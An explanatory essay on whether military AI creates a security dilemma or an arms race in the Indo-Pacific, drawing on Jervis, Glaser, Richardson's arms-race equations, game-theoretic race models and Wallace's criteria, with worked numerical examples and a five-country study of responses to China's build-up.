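# The AI security dilemma and arms-race dynamics in the Indo-Pacific

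## The security dilemma, arms races and military AI

A security dilemma arises when the measures one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how states that would rather avoid war can still arm against each other and end up no safer. Scholars now also apply it to military AI, meaning the machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use for anything from logistics to weapons. Much of the discussion concerns the Indo-Pacific, where the United States and China compete most directly.

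A hypothetical case in the Taiwan Strait shows how the security dilemma would work. Suppose Taiwan buys several thousand drones that use AI to find and hit landing craft even when an enemy jams their radio links. Its planners want them only to stop an invasion fleet. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, notice that a drone able to find a ship at sea might also find one at its pier, or an aircraft parked on a coastal airfield. They cannot inspect the software, so they order attack drones of their own (known in the field as "matching") and jammers to defeat Taiwan's ("countering"). Taiwan now faces a larger force than the one it first feared, and it doubles its order.

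### Herz, Jervis and the four situations

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz, who argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the competition for power continues.

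Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) defines the dilemma as one in which many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". Jervis contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States seldom have such purely defensive options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that the fleet threatened Germany less than a superior German fleet would threaten Britain, because no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that, whatever Britain intended, its fleet could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

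The dilemma is not equally severe everywhere, and Jervis's main contribution was to say what makes it better or worse. He named two variables.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given technology and geography. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack it. If less, each reply is smaller than the last. Suppose a rival adds $100 million of arms, the state restores its safety with $50 million, and the rival answers with $25 million. If the pattern continues, their combined additional spending levels off at $200 million. If each reply must instead be a fifth larger than the step before it, the sequence runs $100 million, $120 million, $144 million and keeps growing. The second question is whether,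 with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to wait. This matters most in a crisis, when a large advantage from striking first would give a frightened government a reason to attack before its equally frightened neighbour does.

The other variable is distinguishability, or whether a rival can tell weapons and postures meant for defence from those meant for attack. Jervis's clearest example is nuclear missiles. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, so each new one makes the rival less safe. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not destroy other submarines. If both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it wanted and the other would have no need to respond. Jervis cautions that this holds only if leaders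 do not come to believe that larger numbers bring political advantage.

Putting the two variables together gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races are likely and crises tempt both sides to strike first. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | A milder dilemma: states content with what they have can often find policies that suit both. Closest case: most of history. |
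| **Attack and defence look different** | Perhaps no dilemma, but aggression may pay. Attackers give themselves away by what they buy, so others get a warning. Jervis gives only a hypothetical nuclear case. | "Doubly stable": states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their own weapons. |

Pre-war Europe appears twice because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected quick, decisive offensives, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Beliefs about weapons can therefore drive an arms race, just as the weapons themselves can. This matters for military AI because no two great powers have yet used it against each other in a major war.

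Liff and Ikenberry (2014), in *Racing toward Tragedy?*, a study of military competition in Asia, treat distinguishability as the more important of the scheme's two variables. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further in rejecting the scheme. He argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. If he is right, the United States and China would compete over military AI whether it favoured attack or defence.

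### When one side wants more than safety

Jervis's four situations describe states that would settle for what they have. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) added two variables. The first is how greedy the rival is, meaning how far its motives go beyond security. Glaser chose "greedy" because "expansionist" and "aggressive" blur the difference between a state that expands out of fear and one that expands because it wants what others have. The latter is more often called a revisionist state, as opposed to a security-seeking one. The other variable is how much the rival knows about the state's own motives. A rival that is confident its neighbour wants only security can stay fairly calm when that neighbour arms, while an unsure rival has to allow for the possibility that the neighbour is greedy.

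A conflict with a revisionist state is not a pure security dilemma, because reassurance will not end a competition that misunderstanding did not cause. If two rival governments could read each other's minds and both were security seekers, each would find that it had little to fear, and both could cut their forces. If one of them wanted the other's territory, mind-reading would confirm the threat, and the victim would arm faster. From outside, however, both cases look like two states arming in turn. Liff and Ikenberry build their study around this difficulty. They add that some states arm for reasons that have little to do with any rival, such as prestige or domestic politics, and can still set off a dilemma.

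Randall Schweller, another theorist, holds that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state exists. Glaser disagrees, since a greedy state may also be afraid. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state poses a harder problem because the forces that deter it may also frighten it. A state with both motives is the hardest to deal with, because strength makes it more afraid while restraint encourages its greed.

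Scholars disagree about how far the security dilemma applies to Taiwan. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, say that China and the United States may be in a security dilemma but that China and Taiwan "certainly are not", because Beijing openly intends to take political control of the island. In their view, Taiwan needs to show strength and has no need to reassure anyone. *Scared Strait* responds to Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, who maintain in their reply, *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?* (2024), that threats always need accompanying assurances, even toward a state that threatens to change the status quo by force, since such a state can also attack out of fear. Chan (2024), in *Taiwan and the Danger of a Sino-American War*, attributes the US-Chinese dispute over the island more to strategic interests and security concerns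 than to clashing values.

Charles Glaser's position falls between these and seems the most useful for thinking about weapons. Glaser accepts that the contest over Taiwan is a dispute about the island's political status and the acceptable means of settling it, and not, strictly speaking, a security dilemma. But the dynamics of the dilemma make the dispute worse, because Beijing regards unification as a matter of its own security. Even purely defensive arms on Taiwan would look threatening to China, since they could embolden the island to declare independence and would weaken China's ability to coerce or invade it. Even if Taiwan bought versions of the drones in the opening illustration with too little range to reach the Chinese coast, Beijing would still have a reason to respond. Away from Taiwan, Glaser thinks the US-Chinese dilemma is mild, because an ocean separates the two homelands and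 both countries can field nuclear forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate.

### What military AI consists of

Most military AI is not a weapon. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts military uses of AI into command and control, information and intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics, and training. UNIDIR's earlier *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023) identified 18 military tasks for AI that come before anyone selects a target.

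Decision-support systems gather and analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action to a commander. The Israeli military has used such software to recommend targets in Gaza, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites as evidence that armies field these systems before testing them adequately. Sensing software picks out ships, vehicles or radio signals from more imagery and sensor data than human analysts could review. Autonomous vehicles move without a pilot or driver. They are autonomous weapons only if, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further human action, so a drone that flies itself but needs a person to choose the target does not qualify.

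In cyber operations, AI can search a country's own networks for vulnerabilities as readily as it can automate break-ins to another's. Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption here, because cyberwarfare has no supply lines to slow it down and already moves at machine speed. Logistics gets less attention but may matter as much in a long war. *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) reports that the researcher Yang Zi told a Singapore workshop that the PLA is probably applying AI to predictive supply planning and drone deliveries.

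Because AI has such varied uses, several writers object to comparing it with the weapons of earlier arms races. Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, says (2021) that AI is less like a missile or a tank than like electricity or the internal combustion engine, which economists call general-purpose technologies. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, examines how such technologies affect armed forces, using electricity as its main case and the submarine as a contrasting single-purpose invention of the same period. It argues that the military effects of a general-purpose technology are broad and slow to arrive, come partly through gains in the wider economy, and favour states with a strong industrial base in that technology. If this is true of AI, a defence ministry's AI budget is a poor guide to how much AI will eventually do for its forces.

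Military AI is much harder to assess than a battleship. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that counting ships or missiles once gave a fair idea of who was ahead, though even then the count did not show whether a navy could use them well. A government can also demonstrate a nuclear weapon by testing it, but *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that AI models offer no equally tangible demonstration.

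Drones and data centres can be counted as easily as battleships. Software is harder to count, and an update could in principle turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without any change visible in satellite images. In Jervis's terms, this is a problem of distinguishability.

### The region, and three questions about it

The rivalry between the United States and China affects most of the others in the Indo-Pacific. China claims Taiwan, which the United States arms but has no defence treaty with. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines are US treaty allies. Japan and China both claim a group of islands in the East China Sea (Senkaku in Japanese, Diaoyu in Chinese), and China's claims in the South China Sea overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam and other coastal states. China's claims are decades older than its military rise, but by 2014, as Liff and Ikenberry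 noted, it was better able to press them. North and South Korea fought a war that ended in 1953 without a peace treaty. Farther west, India disputes a Himalayan border with China and the territory of Kashmir with Pakistan, which gets many of its weapons from China. The United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, as does Russia, which has a long Pacific coast.

Similar purchases on both sides of a border are weak evidence that these states are responding to one another's military AI, whether by matching it or countering it. Two armies may buy the same kind of software simply because it has become good and cheap. Announcements are even weaker evidence, because a government may request money that its legislature never grants, or spend money on systems that never reach a combat unit.

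Even if rivals do respond to one another, the result may not be an arms race, which means abnormally fast military growth by two or more rivals, driven mainly by their competition. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Scharre thinks it is not one, because AI is too diffuse to count as a weapon and military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending did in real arms races. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma. Economists at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) dislike the phrase "arms race" because it draws attention away from AI's uses in the civilian economy.

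Analysts disagree about whether AI makes the dilemma worse. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong thinks the United States and China are already in a "self-reinforcing AI security dilemma", in which American breakthroughs alarm Beijing, Beijing speeds up its own work, and the results alarm Washington. Seow reports both this view and a less worried one from the same workshop, that AI can strengthen armed forces without necessarily destabilising deterrence. The existence of a race does not settle the question, because arms races do not reliably lead to war, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out. Much depends on whether the new systems favour attack or defence. Even a slow arms race could be very dangerous if the weapons rewarded striking first, and a fast race in defensive weapons might make both sides harder to invade, though poorer.

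## How one state's arming leads another to arm

Several steps lead from one country's weapons purchase to another's, and the sequence can stop at any of them. In a hypothetical case, Country A imports most of its oil by sea. To protect its tankers, it orders 200 undersea drones that use AI to recognise the sound of a submarine. Its rival, Country B, keeps part of its nuclear force on submarines.

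B must learn of A's drone order, or at least suspect it, before it can respond. A's leaders may announce the order to please voters or allies, and then B may start to react before A has spent anything. Otherwise B depends on budget documents, satellite photographs and spies. A government that knows how much it could be missing may arm against drones it only suspects. Even photographs of all 200 hulls would not show B whether the software can tell a submarine from a whale.

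B's analysts then have to judge what the drones can do and what A wants them for. The worst possibility is that A plans to track B's missile submarines and sink them at the start of a war. If the analysts overrate the drones, B will probably overspend. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a mathematical study of how knowledge of a rival affects competition, notes that this mistake can lead a state to overinvest in capability. But B has little reason to respond if the analysts decide that the drones are too slow to follow a submarine or that A bought them with a third country in mind, or if B has enough missiles on land to retaliate without its submarines.

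If B does respond, it can match A's drones with its own or counter them with decoys and quieter propellers. Before the First World War, Britain matched other countries' shipbuilding almost automatically, because its policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. The builders of castles and of siege equipment instead spent centuries countering one another. Decoys protect B's submarines without endangering A's tankers, so unlike attack drones, they would give A little reason to respond.

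Finally, A has to interpret B's new drones. A knows that it only wanted to protect its tankers, so it may see them as proof that B was hostile all along rather than as a reply, and order 200 more. If A does recognise them as a reply, it can stop at 200 and promise to keep its own drones out of B's home waters, but B has to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models an extreme version of this problem, in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and tries to convince its rival that it will not exploit that advantage. If the rival is not convinced, it may attack while it still can. In the model, what the leading state would gain by exploiting its advantage depends partly on the signal it has sent. A's promise would likewise be more convincing if it built its drones with too little range to reach B's waters.

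### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, reduced this loop to two equations. They remain the standard mathematical model of an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
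- k and l are the reaction strengths, meaning how fast each country adds arms for every unit the other has.
- a and b stand for fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the more they cost to keep up, and the more this slows further growth.
- g and h stand for grievance, a constant push to arm that does not depend on anyone's level of arms. They are negative for a country that is content.

If ab > kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and the two countries settle at stable levels. The first country's level is (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If ab < kl, each reply provokes a larger one and there is no stable level.

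Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 2. Only the reaction strength varies.

| Reaction strength (k = l) | kl, compared with ab = 0.25 | Each side's arms after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 17.3 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 127.8 | Grows without limit |

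Raising the reaction strength from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles the final level, and raising it to 0.6 removes the limit. Yet the three cases look much alike after two years, so anyone with only a few years of budgets would struggle to tell whether a race will level off.

The equations can also produce a race between two contented countries. With the reaction strength still at 0.6 but the grievances at −2, the countries disarm if both start below 20 units. If both start above 20, their fear of each other's existing arms outweighs their contentment and they race, which is a security dilemma without greed. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is really defensiveness.

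Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total, and the four points fell almost on a straight line, as the equations predict. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks because, as Smith explains, military spending can grow in the same way when there are pressures inside each country, or when both countries are responding to a third. Later attempts to fit the equations to budgets have found only limited support for them.

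The model also leaves out most of what happened between A and B. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They omit how B detects A's arming and judges its intent, and the single number k stands in for everything B's analysts might have concluded. States in the model react immediately, whereas real procurement takes years. The model has no budget limits, although economists often add national income to the equations to allow for them. Richardson did not specify what x and y measure. If they stand for spending, they are a poor guide to capability, since one military may get far more than another out of the same money.

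Adding a third country can change the outcome. At a reaction strength of 0.3, two countries settle at 10 units each. If three countries each react that strongly to both of the others, their arms grow without limit, along the same path as the pair with a reaction strength of 0.6. This matters in Asia, where India watches both China and Pakistan.

Smith also reports an objection from Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued in 1999 that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns to scale, where each further investment yields more than the last. There may then be several stable levels of arms, and an agreement could move both sides from a high level to a low one. The country that is behind has a reason to spend its money on something else. Software may well be such a technology, because it costs a great deal to write and very little to copy.

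### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Unlike Richardson's model, game theory treats arming as a choice. Its best-known model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, a state prefers not to arm as long as its rival doesn't, and arms only because it fears that the rival will. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave the hunt to chase a hare.

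The following payoffs, invented for illustration, make a trust dilemma. Each number is what one state gets, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable here, because a state that armed alone would lower its payoff from 4 to 3, and a state that held back alone would lower its payoff from 2 to 0. A state's better choice depends on the probability, p, that its rival will hold back. Restraint has an average payoff of 4p, and arming has an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if p is above 2/3.

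If the state instead thinks AI will decide the next war, holding back alone would be a disaster, with a payoff of −4. Restraint is then worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. A government that is 80% sure its rival will hold back would do the same in the original case but arm in this one, even though its rival's behaviour and the rewards of peace are the same.

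The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5. Arming then gives a state the higher payoff whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. Fear of losing cannot by itself cause this change. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post about superintelligence, makes the same point: what matters is whether a state would want to go ahead even if it were certain that its rival would not.

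Greedy states, in Charles Glaser's sense, are the most likely to answer yes, and a security seeker unsure whether its rival is greedy has to allow for this when it estimates p. The distinction also affects which remedies can work. In a trust dilemma, good inspections may be enough, because neither side wants to cheat if the other complies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even if the other complies, so an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating.

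*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that a state values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this assumption, a state that slows down to improve safety is worse off whatever its rival does. This result follows directly from how much states are assumed to care about being ahead.

### Models of technology races

Most formal work on AI races concerns systems that do not yet exist. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that can each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country can proceed at a normal pace or rush. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If only one country rushes, the other has a chance x of coming first,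 where x is below one half. If either rushes, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma when it is smaller.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10 points and coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a one-in-four chance of winning. Rushing alone then brings an extra 2 points on average, before subtracting the harm from the shared danger. If that harm is less than 2 points, both countries rush. If it is more, they can agree to go slowly, provided each expects the other to do so. The model assumes that exactly one country will get AGI and that both see the same risks and rewards.

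In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task, would be so dangerous to all sides that each would rather nobody built it. They assume, as supporters of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. A government about to lose the race might then bomb its rival's data centres. The advantage would also arrive so suddenly that there would be little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the winner did control it, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own government.

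Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs for a state are 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low only because holding back alone is barely worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −20, the threshold would rise to 72%. They would reply that, to a state that cares above all about survival, losing control of a superintelligence is just as bad as domination by a rival. This is reasonable, but a state in a race also has some chance of winning safely, and a confident government may give that chance a lot of weight. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, an American government that is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence, and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America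 does not, would go ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. Two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The harm from that catastrophe is C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Under a pause in this model, one of the states still develops superintelligence eventually, and does so safely.

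For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty, the formulas give three ranges for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If winning matters less, at 0.7 on a scale that runs to 1, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may also pause while the other races to overtake it.

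The outcome therefore depends on how C looks to governments. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. The evidence about governments is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but also finds that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence.

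*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents the model closest to present military AI, intended for uses such as autonomous drones, cyberwarfare and intelligence analysis. In the model, two states gradually learn about a new technology and decide in each period whether to use it and how powerful a version to use. A version at the limit of a state's understanding is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing is less bad than a disaster, and how bad it is depends on how hostile the two states are to each other.

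*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the danger is often greatest when the two sides are level. But when hostility is high, a state that is behind and still has a real chance will gamble on technology it does not understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. A state that is hopelessly behind does not take that gamble. Making the technology safer can also increase the overall danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low hostility, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt, and neither ever does if the risk is above about 20%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely.

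Military AI today involves this trade-off between performance and safety, but the assumption that somebody wins outright fits it much less well. According to an analysis on Lawfare, AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing, and advances in weapons have historically given only temporary advantages before they spread. An army with better target-recognition software has an edge until its rival catches up, so for most present systems, being left behind is closer to the 0 in the payoff table than to the −4.

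The main reason for restraint is also weaker for most military uses of AI. Katzke and Futerman, like Roussel and colleagues, base their argument on the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both sides, and few military uses carry that risk. A faulty warning system could start a war that both sides want to avoid, but bad logistics software mostly harms the army that uses it. When the shared danger is small, even a modest advantage from arming is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to AI in general. They think arms control for it is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and it will be so widely used in both.

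States are more likely to cooperate over today's military AI if they treat it as a long series of choices. They buy software every year, with no known final year. Abraham and colleagues note that even in a prisoner's dilemma, players who meet repeatedly with no known end can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, because each can punish the other's cheating later. But states must detect cheating before they can punish it, which is hard with software.

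### Arming that only looks like a reply

All these models concern states that arm with a rival in mind. Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher whom Smith quotes, believed that countries arm mainly for internal reasons. He wrote in 1990 that research into the histories of individual weapons made the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". His view is probably too strong as a general rule, but at least five causes other than a rival's arming can produce purchases that look like responses to it.

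Apart from a rival's arming, the most obvious reason states arm is domestic industry. Companies lobby governments to buy their products, and governments buy from local firms to keep jobs and skills at home. The civilian AI boom adds to this by giving suppliers in many countries new products to offer their armed forces at about the same time.

Bureaucratic interests also sustain military spending, though less visibly. A military service that has won money for a programme wants to keep it, and officers build careers on the programme. Smith notes that in statistical studies, a country's arms in one period very strongly predict its arms in the next. Two rivals' budgets can therefore rise together for years simply because neither defence ministry gives anything up.

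Governments also buy advanced technology for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes work by the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart on the role of prestige in the US-Soviet space race, which may have a parallel in the US-Chinese competition over AI. Seeking prestige also involves a rival, but a government that wants to impress an audience may prefer a spectacular demonstration to a system that would help it in a war.

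A shortage of recruits, like a threat, can lead a state to arm. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, low birth rates mean fewer young people to serve. An uncrewed patrol boat appeals to a navy that cannot find enough sailors, and would still appeal to it if the neighbouring navy stopped growing.

Arming based on lessons from other wars is harder to classify. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, officers around the world saw cheap drones destroy tanks and jamming cut the drones' radio links. Two hostile armies could each conclude that they needed drones that could find targets without a radio link, and order them in the same year without reacting to each other. But each army would still have some enemy in mind when it decided the lesson applied to it.

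A purchase made for domestic reasons can still lead a rival to arm. In the Richardson example with a reaction strength of 0.3, both countries settle at 10 units. Suppose lobbying by one country's arms industry doubles its constant push to arm, from 2 to 4, and nothing else changes. That country's arms rise to 16.25 units, and its rival's rise to 13.75 in response.

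## How researchers test for an arms race, and what they found in Asia

Budgets can rise together for many reasons, so researchers need some rule for deciding when two countries are racing. The political scientist Michael Wallace offered one in a 1979 article, *Arms Races and Escalation*. As Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) sets it out, Wallace's definition has four conditions:

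- The military outlays of two or more countries grow at abnormal rates at the same time.
- The rivalry itself causes the growth, and not domestic forces unconnected with it.
- The countries' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. A military budget doubles in nearly 16 years at 4.5% growth, in just over seven years at 10%, and in about three years at 25%.

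The conditions exclude some cases that people commonly call arms races. A small country that doubles its military budget because it fears a giant neighbour is not in a race, since the two are not comparable. Two countries that arm quickly against different enemies are not racing each other either.

The 10% threshold is only approximate. Scharre notes that other scholars use a different threshold or none, though most look for a rapid rise of some kind. The four European defence budgets that Richardson studied grew by about 9.8% a year between 1909 and 1913, just under Wallace's threshold, yet few historians would deny that Europe was in an arms race. The two figures may also not be directly comparable, because Wallace's rates exclude inflation and Richardson's totals may not.

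Asia is now in a similar grey area. The region's military spending rose 8.1% in 2025, the largest increase since 2009, and China's rose 7.4%, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in *Asia-Pacific defence spending hits post-2009 high* (Buckton, 2026). Both increases are well above what Wallace considered normal but below what he considered an arms race.

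Whether military spending is growing abnormally fast also depends on what it is compared with. Seong Hyeon Choi of the *South China Morning Post* reported that world military spending rose 9.4% in 2024. *Capabilities, Costs, and Constraints* (Idomoto, 2025) reports an average rise of nearly 8% in East Asia. So East Asia was arming fast by Wallace's standard for ordinary times, but a little more slowly than the world as a whole.

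### Scharre's case against an "AI arms race"

American officials have used the phrase "arms race" freely. In 2020 Will Roper, then head of acquisition for the US Air Force, warned about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre thinks the phrase is wrong, and quotes Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of military AI, as saying it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

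Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on comparable capability and interdependent policies. His main argument against calling their AI competition an arms race is that military spending on AI is small. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies invest far more, but Scharre thinks counting their money would only weaken the case for calling this an *arms* race, because most of it does not go into weapons.

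Scharre is probably right about the label, but AI's 0.7% share shows only that AI was not driving total military spending, which is what Wallace's condition concerns. To grow by 10% in a year instead of 4.5%, a $700 billion budget needs an extra $38.5 billion. If all of that went to AI, AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to $43.5 billion, almost nine times as much, in a single year. So AI spending at its 2020 scale could hardly have pushed a country over Wallace's threshold, however frightened its government was. Two countries could also be in an all-out race in ships and missiles while AI took up less than 1% of both budgets.

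Fast growth in AI spending would not prove an arms race either. Any army adopting a new technology goes through a stage of fast growth, such as raising its AI budget from $100 million to $300 million, whether or not it has a rival. Scharre points out that, by Wallace's definition, a state that modernises its forces is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a competitor in mind.

Spending is also a flawed measure because AI is built into so many other things that nobody knows exactly what a military spends on it. Software is easy to copy, so capability could rise sharply in a year when spending barely moved. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes arms-race dynamics as "already observable", alongside the spread of battle-tested AI from one country to another. Wallace's totals would not show that spread.

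Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" because competition can leave both sides worse off without a rapid rise in spending. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons for the First World War partly because it feared French work on them, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant military advantage. With AI, his main worry is that machines will speed up war beyond human control. Scharre also cites Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may even deter the rival, but is harmful if the rival responds.

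Researchers also need different evidence when they change the label. They can test Wallace's growth condition with budgets alone, but they need more to test his condition about causes. To identify a security dilemma, they have to know why governments are arming.

### Liff and Ikenberry's study of five countries

Liff and Ikenberry tried to find out in 2014. Their study predates most military AI, but its method applies to any kind of weapon. They borrowed an approach from two earlier researchers, Seiichiro Takagi and Sahoko Shiga, and asked four questions based on Jervis's and Glaser's variables:

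1. Does attack or defence have the advantage?
2. Can rivals tell defensive weapons from offensive ones?
3. Do clashing aims drive the build-up, with at least one side greedy?
4. If both sides want only security, does each understand the other's motives?

The answers to the last two questions separate what Liff and Ikenberry call type-1 and type-2 settings. In a type-1 setting, a pure security dilemma, both sides are content with the status quo but arm out of fear of each other. In a type-2 setting, at least one side wants to change the status quo at the other's expense.

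A type-1 setting need not produce a full-scale race. Liff and Ikenberry allow for a milder version, in which both sides improve their forces gradually, and for one in which secrecy, ideology or leaders' speeches make the fear worse. Besides budgets and weapons, they count as arming other steps that can alarm a rival, such as moving forces closer to it, training with its enemies, hosting foreign troops and sharing intelligence. This definition suits AI well because an air force can install new software on aircraft it already owns.

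China's military build-up was the background to all five cases. Its official defence budget had grown by at least 10% in every year but one since 1990, before adjusting for inflation.

| Country | Territorial dispute with China | Some of what it did or planned | Driver, according to Liff and Ikenberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | None | A 2009 plan to double the submarine fleet and buy 100 F-35 fighters; 2,500 US Marines to be based at Darwin | Type 1 |
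| **Japan** | Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands | Submarine fleet to grow from 16 to 22; forces moved towards the south-western islands; a new amphibious force | Types 1 and 2 |
| **Singapore** | None | New submarines; US warships based there | Type 1, but much milder |
| **Vietnam** | Spratly and Paracel Islands | Defence budget up 70% in 2011; six submarines ordered from Russia | Type 2 |
| **United States** | None of its own, though it is at odds with China over Taiwan | 60% of the navy's ships to be based in the Pacific by 2020 | Increasingly type 1 |

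Australia and Vietnam show how the method can separate arming driven by uncertainty about China's intentions from arming driven by an existing dispute. Australia planned to buy submarines and Vietnam ordered some, both with China in mind. Australia is far from China and has no territory that China claims, so it feared what China might do in the future. In a leaked assessment, Australian intelligence agencies and government departments agreed that China's build-up went beyond what it would need for a war over Taiwan, and that Beijing's secrecy made a serious miscalculation more likely. More openness from China might have eased these fears. Vietnam had fewer doubts about China's intentions because the two countries had sometimes fought over the islands, and Liff and Ikenberry found little evidence that misunderstanding played any part.

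Japan worried about China's growing forces in general and about Chinese ships around the Senkaku Islands in particular. In an internal document, its defence ministry aimed to keep Japanese and American superiority in the area so that China would "abandon its ambition" to threaten them. Liff and Ikenberry see the security dilemma in this reasoning, since it assumes that a rival faced with more arms will give up rather than buy more of its own.

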